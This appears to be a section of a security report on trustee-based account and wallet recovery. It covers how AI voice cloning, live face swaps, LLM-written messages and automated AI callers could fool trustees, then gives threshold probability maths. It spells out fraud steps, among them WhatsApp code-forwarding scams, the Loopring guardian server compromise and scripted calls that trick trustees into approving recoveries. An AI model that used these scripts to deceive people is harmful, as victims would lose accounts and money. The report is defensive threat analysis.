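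In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind and got a lower figure. Their 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures. The software made each clone from a single recording. These recordings averaged about 12 seconds, not much longer than a voicemail greeting.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
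|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The recordings probably explain much of the gap. Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, and listeners often failed to match even two real recordings of the same person. In both tests, listeners took a clone for the same person somewhat less often than a real recording, but much more often than a different person's voice.

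Averages also don't show how much clones vary. For 26% of the cloned pairs in Tang and Groh's test, most listeners thought the two voices belonged to different people. An attacker can make several clones and discard the bad ones before calling, so the average may understate the danger.

### Telling a clone from a real voice

A trustee who has read about voice cloning may wonder whether the caller is a machine. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to judge whether voices were real or artificial. They recognised 61% of the clones as artificial but also called a third of the real voices fake, whereas guessing would have labelled 50% of each as fake.

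Müller and Choong (2026) found nearly the same rate for commercial software in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. In their online game, 1,768 people heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or fake. The players caught 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are also the easiest for an attacker to obtain. According to Notebookcheck, listeners in a British study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time.

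Suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because it also leads people to reject real voices. When Müller and his colleagues ran a similar game in 2021, players accepted 73% of the real recordings. Players in 2026 accepted only 64%, but caught about the same share of fakes. If Alice's brother judged callers as the 2026 players did, he would turn away the real Alice 36% of the time and accept a commercial fake 39% of the time. Half the clips in the game were fake, so the players had more reason to be suspicious than he does. He would probably turn Alice away less often and accept impostors more often.

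Training helps little. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell those voices from real ones. Players in the online game improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15 rounds. However, the game showed them the right answer after every clip, and the later score may be higher partly because some of the weaker players stopped early.

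Participants in these tests also concentrate on the voice, while a trustee is thinking about a friend in trouble. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites research in which inattentive listeners did little better than chance, and argues that existing tests overestimate people's ability to detect fakes. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to newsreaders and found no general decline in accuracy. Hearing that a sister's phone has been stolen is probably more distracting than a memory task, but nobody in either line of research seems to have tested that.

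### Does knowing the owner help?

There is only weak evidence that someone who has heard a voice for decades, as Alice's brother has heard hers, would notice flaws in an AI imitation that a stranger would miss. Few studies have tested familiar voices, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

Several studies used celebrities' voices. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned interview clips to 28 Spanish speakers. Those who knew a celebrity's voice classified 77% of the clips correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had made at least three versions of each clone and kept the best, as a careful attacker might. They also cite an earlier survey of 200 people that found a much larger difference, with accuracy of about 50% for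 unfamiliar voices and about 80% for familiar ones.

CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family* reports preliminary findings in the opposite direction. Among 120 listeners, accuracy was about 73% for clones of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited following, and 63% for clones of Donald Trump. People can judge a clip by what they know about the speaker instead of by the sound, as one listener did in deciding that a clip must be genuine because the speaker sounded like an "idiot". But accuracy may have been lower for Trump simply because his voice is easier to clone.

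People don't know celebrities the way they know their friends. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment with the cloned voice of a university professor whom the 102 participants knew. The participants recognised the clone only 37% of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this doesn't mean they did worse than guessing, and the figure isn't comparable with the 61% for strangers' voices.

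Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, tested 17 Mandarin speakers with the voices of acquaintances and strangers. The participants matched a real voice to an artificial version of the same person's voice 85% of the time, and knowing the speaker made no significant difference. When they knew the speaker, they answered faster and gave lower similarity scores. But the lower scores covered all pairs, including pairs of real voices, so they don't show that participants noticed the clones. The study used only two familiar speakers and very short sentences.

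In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated real and cloned recordings of themselves and a friend. They rated the clones as less trustworthy than the real recordings, or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the real voices. This is the best sign that friends seem to notice something strangers miss, but a trustee may still give a code to a voice that sounds slightly less trustworthy.

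Familiarity with a voice may even help an impostor. Tang and Groh cite research showing that listeners tend to mistake two recordings of one person for two different people, but less often when they know the speaker. Someone who knows Alice has heard her tired, upset and with a cold. Her brother may therefore accept an odd-sounding voice that a stranger would judge to be someone else's. If the caller claims to have just been robbed, that gives her brother a reason for her to sound strange.

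The experiment closest to a trustee's position is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which tested seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair had their voice cloned, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the first person's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work particularly well in a family emergency. Because the study was so small, it is better evidence of how the deception works than of how often it succeeds. It also shows that an impostor can make Alice's own number appear on the trustee's phone, and so doesn't have to explain an unfamiliar one.

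A cloned voice is less convincing when listeners can see that its source is artificial. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) examined familiar voices coming from artificial characters and found that the mismatch between voice and appearance mattered more to listeners than their familiarity with the speaker. The paper advises designers to treat a cloned familiar voice as a weak sign of identity. Alice's brother can't see such a mismatch over the phone.

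### Faces on a live video call

To pose as Alice on video, an attacker needs pictures of her face and usually a person to sit in front of the camera. Software puts her face over that person's and makes it copy their expressions. The attacker can combine this with a cloned voice.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) shows that face-swapping works live on modest equipment. The researchers ran two face-swapping tools at 30 frames per second on one machine with a single graphics card, and fed the result into a video stream as if it came from a webcam. Between them, six volunteers impersonated 24 other people. The researchers matched each volunteer to faces of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either is especially likely to make the swap unconvincing. An attacker therefore needs an actor who matches the target in both, but finding one shouldn't be hard.

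The researchers were testing software that checks whether a face is live, so no human judged the fakes. Studies with human judges have mostly used recorded clips, and their results vary widely. Barrington and colleagues cite some in which people did only slightly better than chance on videos of someone talking, and another in which people identified fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. We can't infer much from either result about a live call between siblings. Alice's brother knows how she smiles and can ask the caller to move, but a small, blurry picture on a phone hides many flaws.

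The 2014 experiment by Libonati and colleagues is still one of the few measurements from a live conversation, but its avatars were too crude to give an estimate for 2026. Little evidence therefore supports Bitkey's advice to contact a friend "ideally over video". An impostor without a good face swap can also claim the camera on a borrowed phone is broken and continue by voice.

### Writing like the owner

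Text messages are easier to fake than a call. The impostor doesn't have to imitate a voice or face, and a one-minute pause looks normal. A language model can imitate someone's spelling, jokes and favourite phrases from samples of their writing. Public posts provide some samples, but the best source is a hijacked account, which may contain years of messages to the trustee the attacker wants to deceive. A message sent from that account also appears below the genuine ones.

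*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a related skill by having an AI system research people and write emails tailored to them, without human help. Among 101 participants, 54% of those who received these emails clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for control emails. Clicking a link takes less trust than sending someone a friend's recovery code. Still, the large effect of personal details suggests that the 4% success rate of the generic email in the 2009 trustee test is a poor guide to what a modern attacker could achieve.

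The emails didn't claim to come from a friend, and no published study seems to have tested whether people notice when AI writes to them in a friend's style. The closest experiment is probably Dabbour and Somayaji's, which used a human impostor. Its participants relied more on shared knowledge than on style. If trustees do the same, an impostor gains less from imitating Alice's punctuation perfectly than from knowing where she and her brother went on holiday.

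### Knowing what the owner knows

An impostor can answer a personal question if the answer is somewhere they can search. Some answers are public, such as an employer, a wedding date or a photo of a dog. Others are in data stolen from companies, such as old addresses and phone numbers. The most useful are in private messages, photos and calendars, and an impostor who has taken over an account or unlocked a stolen phone may have all of these.

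AI makes it faster to research a target. The system in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* did its own research on each recipient, and the research and writing together took notably less time than they did by hand. Fraudsters already use leaked data to sound legitimate. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, one participant described a scam against her boyfriend in which the callers combined personal details from data breaches with coordinated calls and texts to get money through Apple Pay. Her account doesn't establish how much of the scam was automated.

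A trustee's test question is harder for an impersonator to answer if the memory it relies on left no record. Dabbour and Somayaji's participants used the question of where two friends had bought bubble tea, which a tagged photo or a card payment could reveal. A language model could look for the answer while the caller pretends to think. Something Alice once whispered to her brother in a cinema is probably safe, as long as neither of them ever wrote about it.

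Even a wrong answer may not end the attack, because real people forget things too, especially when they are upset. If a caller doesn't remember the bubble tea, Alice's brother would have to decide whether the caller is an impostor or his sister has forgotten. An impostor can also mention a few true details early in the call so that the brother never thinks to ask a test question.

### When AI runs the whole call

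The skills described so far could all help a human impostor, but an AI system can also hold the conversation itself. For a podcast in 2024, the journalist Evan Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to ChatGPT and had it phone people, including his family, friends and colleagues. Farsight's *Is anyone there?* describes the recipients as unwitting and the conversations as "weird, often funny, and sometimes disturbing". The podcast was journalism and gives no success rate, but it shows that a voice clone connected to a chatbot could already hold live calls with people who knew the voice.

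ViKing, the AI caller in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, also held live calls, and participants learned only afterwards that it was an AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that such systems can extract sensitive information "at substantial rates". However, participants were role-playing and risked nothing by giving the information away, so the results could be too high for a real call. They could also be too low, because the experimenters couldn't use participants' personal information, which a real attacker would try to do.

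The largest recent experiment, reported in *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, used recordings instead of live calls. Each of 4,100 American adults judged one recording or transcript and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The callers included humans and six AI voice systems, and their stories ranged from a problem with a credit card to a sister in distress.

Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36.1% for the plea from a sister, which used a cloned voice, and about 10% for the credit card story, judging by the published odds. So a plea from a relative worked several times better than a call from a company, even though the voice wasn't that of the participant's own sister. Her voice might have persuaded more of them. But "unsure" counted as compliance, and some people who are unsure on a questionnaire would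 hang up on a real call.

Participants called most AI voices artificial, but they also recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, so they seem to have distrusted all callers. Their willingness to comply was better predicted by how persuasive they found the caller than by whether they thought it was a machine. A small flaw in the voice may therefore not stop a trustee from complying if the story is persuasive.

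Bhatti and colleagues got a starker result from a much smaller test. They played 16 scam clips to 22 people, who correctly labelled only 37.5% of them as AI or human. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The voices were generic, and with only two AI and two human ones, a different choice of speakers could easily have changed the score. People said they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI clips had all of these.

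Automation also changes the cost of an attack. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, mass phone scams would lose about $27 an hour with a human caller on US wages, but could earn $1 to $3 an hour with the better AI systems. At that rate, it would take months of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system. But someone trying to empty a cryptocurrency wallet with a large balance could afford skilled human callers too, and would gain from automation mainly by being able to call all the trustees at once.

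None of these experiments measures the chance that a trustee who has been told about impostors completes a recovery for a fake owner, which is the most important number for a recovery scheme. The listening tests measure whether people recognise a voice, and the survey measures what they say they would do. The 45% success rate in the 2009 phone test doesn't measure that chance either, because the callers didn't need to imitate anyone. The steps a trustee must take before he can share a code give him time to think, but giving a friend a code feels less risky than sending money because the trustee has nothing of his own to lose.

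### Known cases

The best-documented large-scale use of a cloned voice was a message rather than a conversation. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters, by one estimate, received a call in US president Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, had paid $150 for the fake. Kramer was fined $6 million and faced criminal charges, and the telecommunications company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. The authorities established who made the recording and how, but not how many people believed it.

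A 2020 fraud is closer to account recovery because the victim knew the person he thought he was talking to. According to *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The caller wanted him to authorise transfers of $35 million. *Warning* states that the manager sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong, but a Forbes headline cited by CREST calls it a $35 million heist. According to the same headline, police found that fraudsters had cloned the director's voice.

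Fraudsters have used fake video too. In February 2024 CNN reported that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer, a case that Müller and Choong also cite. The fake was good enough for that call, but that doesn't mean it could have answered a suspicious colleague's questions, since a fake that only has to give instructions can be a recording.

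AI has also been used to fake the voices of people known only in their own communities. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an AI-generated recording that made a high-school principal in Maryland appear to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He had to go on leave, and police protected his home after he and his family received threats.

It is harder to verify the use of AI in family emergency scams. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said that a neighbour had lost $15,000 to a call with an AI-generated voice. The story may well be true, but a victim who hears what sounds like a crying relative on a bad line often can't tell afterwards whether the voice was cloned or a good actor's, and usually has no recording to check.

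## What if the attacker poses as a trustee or as the service?

An attacker who can't pass for Alice has other ways into her account. They can get themselves appointed as a trustee, break into a real trustee's account, call Alice in a trustee's name, pose as the service's support staff, or pay a trustee to help. AI makes most of these easier. But in the theft from Loopring wallets in June 2024, probably the best-documented case of a guardian approving a thief's request, the attacker deceived only a company's server and didn't imitate anyone's voice.

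### Getting appointed under a friend's name

Suppose Alice gets a call from someone who sounds like her brother. The caller says he has a new phone and asks her to replace his old guardian address with one he will text her. If she does, the attacker becomes a trustee. The wallet's later checks will then accept the attacker's approval, because it does come from an address Alice chose.

The security company Cantina reports that attackers have persuaded wallet users to add addresses in this way under the name of a known contact, though it gives no figures or named cases. An Ethereum address is a long string of characters, so Alice can't tell whose it is by looking at it. Attackers also hide the instruction to change a guardian inside a transaction that looks harmless, so a victim may not know she has appointed anyone.

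Cantina wants wallets to show clearly who each guardian is and to freeze the guardian list when a recovery starts, so that anyone added later can't vote on it. Freezing doesn't help if the attacker joined the list the week before. A waiting period before new guardians can act, like Google's, gives Alice time to mention the change to her real brother.

Voice cloning makes the call more convincing, and this caller doesn't ask for money or a code. But Alice still has full access to her account and no reason to hurry, so she can call her brother back on his old number.

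Facebook's first version of Trusted Friends let the person requesting recovery choose the helpers, so an attacker did not need to make this call. Javed (2013) showed in *Trusted Friend Attack* that an attacker could use this to take over an account completely. The attack worked best for someone already on the victim's friend list and was unlikely to work for anyone else. One variant needed a single attacker and another needed three. Javed also found that anyone who knew a person's username could block the feature for them.

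Facebook blocked this attack in 2013, but fake friends are now easier to create. A language model can post and chat as dozens of invented people for months, until one seems close enough to the account owner to be a trustee.

### Taking over a trustee's account

An attacker who breaks into the brother's account gets past the service's check that the approval comes from the brother. In Microsoft's 2009 scheme, access to his inbox was enough to collect his code.

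A second login step is only a partial defence. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, describes phishing pages that copy a real login page and capture both the password and the session cookie, the data that keeps a browser signed in. With the cookie, the attacker can enter the account without repeating the second step. AI mainly helps the attacker write the message that brings the victim to the page, since personalised emails get far more clicks than generic ones.

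An attacker can also use one stolen account to help compromise others. Javed described a chain of accounts hacked this way, and Gong and Wang later studied how far such attacks could spread. Even if the brother's account isn't enough to approve a recovery, it contains his conversations with Alice and everyone else who trusts him.

### Friends who ask for codes

Criminals have used hijacked accounts to ask friends for codes since at least 2017, when they exploited Facebook's trusted contacts feature by pretending to need help with recovery. The digital rights group Access Now heard about the scam through its helpline, mostly from human rights defenders and activists in the Middle East and North Africa. By then, Facebook's real trusted contacts had to generate codes themselves, so an unrequested code was a sign of fraud, but few people knew how the feature worked.

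Scammers have since reused the story on other platforms. *Identity Criminals Add New Twist to Facebook & Instagram Account Hack Scams* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2022) describes a "friend" who claims to need help getting back into an account and sends a link that locks the victim out of theirs. In Taiwan, messages from hijacked accounts asked friends to help with "auxiliary verification" for the messaging app LINE. LINE has no such feature, according to a police notice quoted by the fact-checking site Cofacts. The story works because it sounds like something a messaging app might offer.

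The WhatsApp version doesn't mention recovery at all. According to AsiaOne's *Police warn public against WhatsApp account scams*, it goes like this:

1. The scammer enters the victim's phone number in WhatsApp, which sends the victim a login code.
2. A message arrives from a friend whose account the scammer already controls. The "friend" claims that the code was meant for them and went to the victim by mistake.
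3. The victim forwards the code, and the scammer logs in and shuts the victim out.
4. The scammer repeats this with the victim's contacts.

Singapore's police had heard of no financial losses when they issued that warning in March 2026. By May, they had received at least 52 reports since April of a variant in which the attacker then asked for money, according to AsiaOne's *Received a friend's WhatsApp message asking for a fund transfer?*. In October, The Independent Singapore's *WhatsApp account takeover scams hit 128 cases as fraudsters pose as friends* reported that attackers who used hijacked accounts to request money had caused losses of at least S$249,000 since September. These figures cover reported losses and attempts, so they don't show what share of friends comply.

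In the Times of Malta's *Rise in WhatsApp attacks, police urge vigilance*, two victims of a similar wave in Malta in 2024 explain why they complied. Kurt Sansone, a newspaper editor, had been discussing the access code for a gate with a friend when the six digits arrived. He assumed they belonged to that conversation and forwarded them. Andrew Azzopardi, an academic and radio host, got his request in Maltese, marked urgent, from a friend who had often been in hospital.

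Both men seem to have been unlucky in the timing. An attacker whose language model can read a hijacked account's messages wouldn't have to rely on luck. The model could search for a friend in hospital or a conversation about a gate and write the request to fit. It could do this in Maltese, and in hundreds of chats at once.

### Calling the owner as a trustee

The same trick could work on Alice if the attacker cloned her brother's voice. With Google and Bitkey, the owner reads a code to the trustee, so the attacker could call during a genuine recovery and ask for it. The code alone would gain the attacker little, because only the brother's Google account or Bitkey app can accept it, and the attacker would have to control that too. In RSA's 2006 scheme, the same caller would ask for Alice's PIN.

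The call is probably more dangerous when Alice isn't recovering anything. The attacker, posing as her brother, says he has just received a warning that someone is trying to take over her account, and that she can stop it by reading him the code on her phone. The attacker has just requested that code, which resets her password. This bypasses the trustees by attacking the ordinary login or reset process. It also exploits the warning system, since Alice expects a trustee to warn her. A trustee giving a genuine warning doesn't need a code from her, and she can cancel the recovery herself.

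### Posing as the service

An attacker posing as support staff can use any fluent voice. Alice's brother has never spoken to Google's support team, so he has no familiar voice to compare it with.

Account holders already get calls from people posing as the service. An employee of the email company Proton heard from a polished caller with an American accent who claimed to be from Google. The caller said someone had tried to change the employee's recovery address and that an email about it was already in his inbox. The employee hung up before the caller asked for anything. The consumer organisation Which? describes a version where the caller triggers a real security code and tells the victim to read it out to confirm their identity.

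The attacker could adapt this for a trustee by calling Alice's brother and saying, "Someone is trying to steal your sister's account. To block them, choose 42 on your screen." The attacker has started the recovery, and 42 is the number on the attacker's page, so the brother approves the recovery if he chooses it. With a wallet, the caller could tell the trustee that approving the recovery cancels it. There seems to be no published case of this happening to a trustee.

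Criminals have used a similar scam, posing as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to steal from its customers. *First half of the 2025 report* (2025), by the blockchain security company SlowMist, describes callers who spoofed Coinbase's phone number and sent fake support tickets by email or text. They told customers to move their money to a safer wallet and supplied its seed phrase. Customers thought they were setting up their own wallet, but the callers already had the key. SlowMist says these scams cost Coinbase users more than $100 million. A guardian who accepts a new owner's address from a caller would make the same mistake with someone else's money.

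The callers knew whom to target partly because criminals had bribed customer service staff abroad for names, addresses and emails. The criminals also bought leaked data, and used tools such as ChatGPT to sort it and write text messages. AI made the attack easier to prepare, whoever made the calls. Judging by the survey that compared a sister's plea with a credit card call, a fake support agent may persuade fewer people than a fake sister. But an attacker posing as support needs no recordings of Alice and can use the same script on every customer's trustees.

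Attackers can also deceive real support staff. Javed examined password recovery on 50 popular social networks. He compromised accounts on six of them and got an account blocked on one large network. He attributed these results to weak recovery features and to "untrained and naive support teams". According to Information Security Buzz, he created accounts to play the victim, then tried to persuade customer support to give him access to them. An employee who can override the normal process is in effect a trustee for every account at the company, although no customer chose them.

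### Buying a trustee's help

No identity check catches a bribed trustee, because the right person approves the request on the right device. Only other trustees, an additional proof or an alarm can then stop the attack.

There seems to be no documented case of someone paying a trustee to approve a false recovery. The bribes in the Coinbase case bought customer data, not approvals. In a related trade, scammers and marketers rent people's accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. The South China Morning Post cites a state media report of offers of up to 1,000 yuan ($143) a day, though two students started at 80 yuan ($11.45). Some people will lend their online identity to a stranger for little money, but they weren't betraying a particular friend, as a bribed trustee would be.

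AI can make it easier to find a trustee who is in debt or on bad terms with the owner, though it doesn't lower the price of bribing one. It also gives a corrupt trustee an excuse. Once voice clones are common, a brother who sold his approval can say the caller sounded exactly like Alice, and she may have no way to disprove it.

### The Loopring theft

Loopring, a company that built financial software on Ethereum, offered a smart-contract wallet that could be recovered with approval from more than half of its guardians. Loopring added its own service, the Official Guardian, to each new wallet by default. Owners who lost their device could prove their identity to Loopring through two-factor authentication, using a code sent to a registered address, and Loopring would then approve the recovery. If an owner had added no other guardians, Loopring's approval was enough.

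On 9 June 2024 an attacker gained full control of the server that stored the 2FA records. According to Loopring, the attack on each wallet went as follows:

1. The attacker replaced the owner's 2FA details with the attacker's own email address.
2. The attacker requested a recovery of the wallet.
3. Loopring's system sent the verification code to the address on record, which was now the attacker's.
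4. The attacker entered the code, and the Official Guardian signed its approval.
5. The wallet's program checked the signature, found it valid and gave the attacker control.
6. The attacker transferred the money out. They also restored the original 2FA details, which at first made Loopring suspect an insider.

The attacker took money from 58 of more than 40,000 wallets. The Block's *Loopring suffers $5 million hack after 'Guardian' two-factor authentication service is compromised* (2024) put the loss at about $5 million, or an average of roughly $86,000 for each of the 58. The attacker may well have picked the wallets with the most money, since anyone can look up the balances.

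The attacker also compromised three or four wallets that had more than one guardian (Loopring's post-mortem gives both numbers), although The Block had reported on the day of the theft that such wallets were safe. In each case, the second guardian was another Loopring wallet whose only guardian was the Official Guardian, so both approvals depended on the same server. The attacker took over the guardian wallet and gained its approval as well.

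The attacker had probably been inside Loopring's servers for weeks. SlowMist traced malware there back to 19 April, five days before a theft of the company's own funds. After that first theft, Loopring replaced its keys and restricted access to them, but didn't search its systems thoroughly. AI may not have played any part, though it can make this kind of attack cheaper too. By 2025, according to SlowMist, criminals could rent a chatbot built to help write malware for as little as $189 a month.

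Loopring said it could do nothing to offset the victims' losses, and police in Singapore declined the case because no victim was Singaporean and the server was in the United States. Loopring also pointed out that it had advised owners to use at least three guardians. It had warned in its risk disclosure that hackers might take control of the Official Guardian. But Loopring had chosen the default, so it was asking owners to fix a weakness that came with the wallet.

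### When one guardian serves thousands of wallets

An impostor who fools Alice's brother gets one approval for one wallet, but an attacker who breaks into a company that acts as guardian for 40,000 wallets can get an approval for each, which justifies months of work and paying for expert help. The company may still be harder to fool than her brother, since its staff can demand documents and don't panic when a caller cries. It is useful as one of several guardians, as long as its approval alone doesn't meet the threshold. If Alice had needed approval from any two of Loopring, her brother and her neighbour, the attacker who broke into Loopring would still have needed one more. She would also have to check that neither her brother nor her neighbour relied on Loopring's guardian.

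After the theft, Loopring required an employee to review every recovery. A reviewer might notice dozens of requests in one day, but one who checked a single request against the 2FA record would have found that it matched, because the attacker had changed the record. A warning sent to the address in that record would also have gone to the attacker.

A company that serves as a guardian can also close. Loopring announced the end of its wallet service in 2025 and shut down its exchange in June 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum zkRollup project Loopring sunsets DEX, citing lack of meaningful adoption* (2026). An owner whose only guardian is a company needs to replace it before it shuts down.

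### What a voice can't sign

A wallet verifies a guardian's approval by checking a signature, a number that the guardian's device calculates from the request and a private key. No recording of Alice's brother contains any information about his key, so even a perfect clone of his voice can't produce his signature. The attacker can't reuse an old signature for a new request either, because the signature stops matching if a single character of the request changes. An attacker might be able to submit the same approval twice, a flaw that Cantina lists among those found in wallet audits, but a counter prevents this.

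Schemes that identify the trustee by an email address or phone number lack this protection. An attacker can break into the inbox, or persuade a phone company to move the number to a new SIM card.

| Scheme | What the trustee needs in order to help | Is control of the trustee's email inbox enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2009 | A link sent by email | Yes |
| Facebook Trusted Contacts | A Facebook login | Often, because the inbox can receive a password reset |
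| Google | A Google Account and a device signed in to it | Only if it lets the attacker sign in as the trustee |
| Apple | A secret stored in the trustee's iCloud Keychain | No |
| Bitkey | A private key in the trustee's app | No |
| Ethereum guardian with their own key | That key | No |
| Ethereum guardian identified by email | Proof of control of the address | Yes |

Google requires a recovery contact to have a Google Account, so the security of this recovery method depends heavily on how well the contact protects that account. If Alice's contact is her brother and he uses a weak password, her account is easier to steal, however careful she is.

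Device keys prevent an attacker from acting in a trustee's place, but the trustee can still use the key to approve an attacker's request. Loopring's guardian had a proper signing key, and the attacker didn't need to steal it because Loopring's system would sign with it for anyone who entered the right emailed code. Alice's brother creates the same weakness if he signs whenever a caller sounds like her.

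Key holders can also sign something other than what they intended. In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the attackers' code altered a transaction around the moment of signing. According to the security company NCC Group, it restored the original data immediately after the signature, before the record went to the server. The signature was real, but it authorised a different transaction from the one on record.

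A guardian's device should therefore describe what the approval will do clearly enough to expose a false story. If Alice's brother thinks he is cancelling a theft, reading "Give a new person control of Alice's wallet" may stop him. If he sees only a long address and an "Approve" button, he has to rely on the caller's explanation.

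## How much protection does a threshold give when trustees can be fooled?

A threshold protects an owner well when impostors rarely fool trustees, but much less when they often do. Suppose each of Alice's five trustees independently has a 5% chance of helping an impostor, roughly the success rate of the forged email in 2009. An impostor who needs help from three of them succeeds about 0.12% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the success rate of phone calls from people close to the owner, the impostor succeeds 41% of the time.

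### One account

Let s be the spoofing probability, n the number of trustees and k the threshold. If the trustees decide independently, the chance that exactly i of them help the attacker is C(n, i) sⁱ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The attacker succeeds if k or more help, so we add up those cases:

P = C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + … + sⁿ.

For three of five at 5%, this gives

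10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The same formula gives Alice's own chance of recovery if we replace s with the probability that a trustee is reachable and willing to help. The last column below assumes that probability is 80%.

| Trustees needed, out of five | Attacker, s = 5% | Attacker, s = 20% | Attacker, s = 45% | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 67% | 95% | 99.97% |
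| 2 | 2.3% | 26% | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 41% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 13% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 33% |

Raising the threshold from three to four cuts a persuasive attacker's chance from 41% to 13%, but it also cuts Alice's own chance from 94% to 74%. A last resort that fails a quarter of honest owners is hard to defend. Alice's figures assume that each trustee helps her 80% of the time, which is plausible. In the 2009 reliability test, 17 of the 19 owners who reached anyone got three codes from four trustees, about what the formula gives if each trustee helps 85% of the time.

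Blockchain Commons' *Project Proposal* for a new recovery scheme points out that a high threshold also takes more time, because every extra person has to check the owner's identity again.

Adding trustees can ease the trade-off. If recovery requires five of seven trustees, an attacker with a 45% chance of fooling each one succeeds 15% of the time, almost as rarely as with four of five, while Alice succeeds 85% of the time instead of 74%. But this works only if the sixth and seventh trustees are as careful as the first five. They may not be, since Alice presumably chose the people she trusted most first.

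If an impostor fools more than half of the people they approach, requiring approval from three of five trustees protects an account less than relying on a single trustee. This is because the attacker can fail with two trustees and still get in, just as Alice can recover her account without two of them. At a spoofing probability of 80%, the attacker gets three of the five approvals 94% of the time.

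Apple and Google need only one contact's help, so the first row applies to them, and each extra contact gives an attacker another chance. If the chance of fooling each contact is 5%, an impostor who tries all of Alice's contacts will fool at least one 23% of the time if she has five, and 40% of the time if she has ten, Google's maximum. The danger to the account is lower than these figures, because both companies can require more than a contact's help and a contact who refuses may warn Alice.

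### Choosing the threshold

Chang and Tsay, in *How Secure Backup Systems Prevent Recovery Failures*, combine both risks in one number. If P is the chance that an attack succeeds and Q the chance that the owner's recovery fails, the chance that at least one of these happens is

F = P + Q − PQ.

With five trustees who are each reachable 80% of the time, the threshold with the lowest F is two at a spoofing probability of 5%, three at 20% and four at 45%. The best threshold therefore rises as impostors improve, but F at that threshold also rises, from 3% to 11% to 36%.

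*Optimizing Failure Rates in Trustee-Based Recovery Systems* (Chang and Tsay, 2025) finds that three is the best threshold for six trustees, but it assumes that only 0.1% of trustees are unavailable. At that rate, an owner would fail to reach three of the six in about one in 67 billion recoveries. If 20% were unavailable, the owner would fail in about one in 59. The result is therefore of little use for choosing a threshold for real friends, who travel, change numbers and forget what they agreed to do.

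F also weights an attack and a lockout equally. If Alice is ten times as likely to lock herself out as to face an attack, and would lose everything in either case, requiring two of five trustees is her best choice even at a spoofing probability of 45%. A well-known person with a large wallet balance might instead be ten times as likely to face an attack as a lockout, and should then require all five.

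*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) distinguishes between keys that are lost, so that nobody has them, leaked, so that both the owner and the attacker have them, and stolen, so that only the attacker has them. If Alice's brother is a trustee and can't be reached, he is like a lost key. If he has believed an impostor, he is closer to a leaked key, because he can still help the real Alice. If an attacker takes over his account and shuts him out, he is like a stolen key.

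Eyal searched every way of combining up to five keys. With three keys, requiring any two was the best rule for a wide range of realistic risks. For example, if each key has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leaking, a wallet using this rule fails 1.45% of the time. With four keys and no theft, requiring any two keys is usually best if loss is more likely than leaking, and requiring any three is usually best if leaking is more likely. Voice cloning makes leaks more likely without making trustees harder to reach, which favours requiring three of four, the rule Microsoft tested.

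The best rule doesn't have to be a plain threshold. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) developed an algorithm that finds nearly optimal rules for larger numbers of credentials. They found that adding a few weak credentials, such as a password the owner never wrote down, could make a wallet orders of magnitude less likely to fail. The rule has to take account of how each credential tends to fail.

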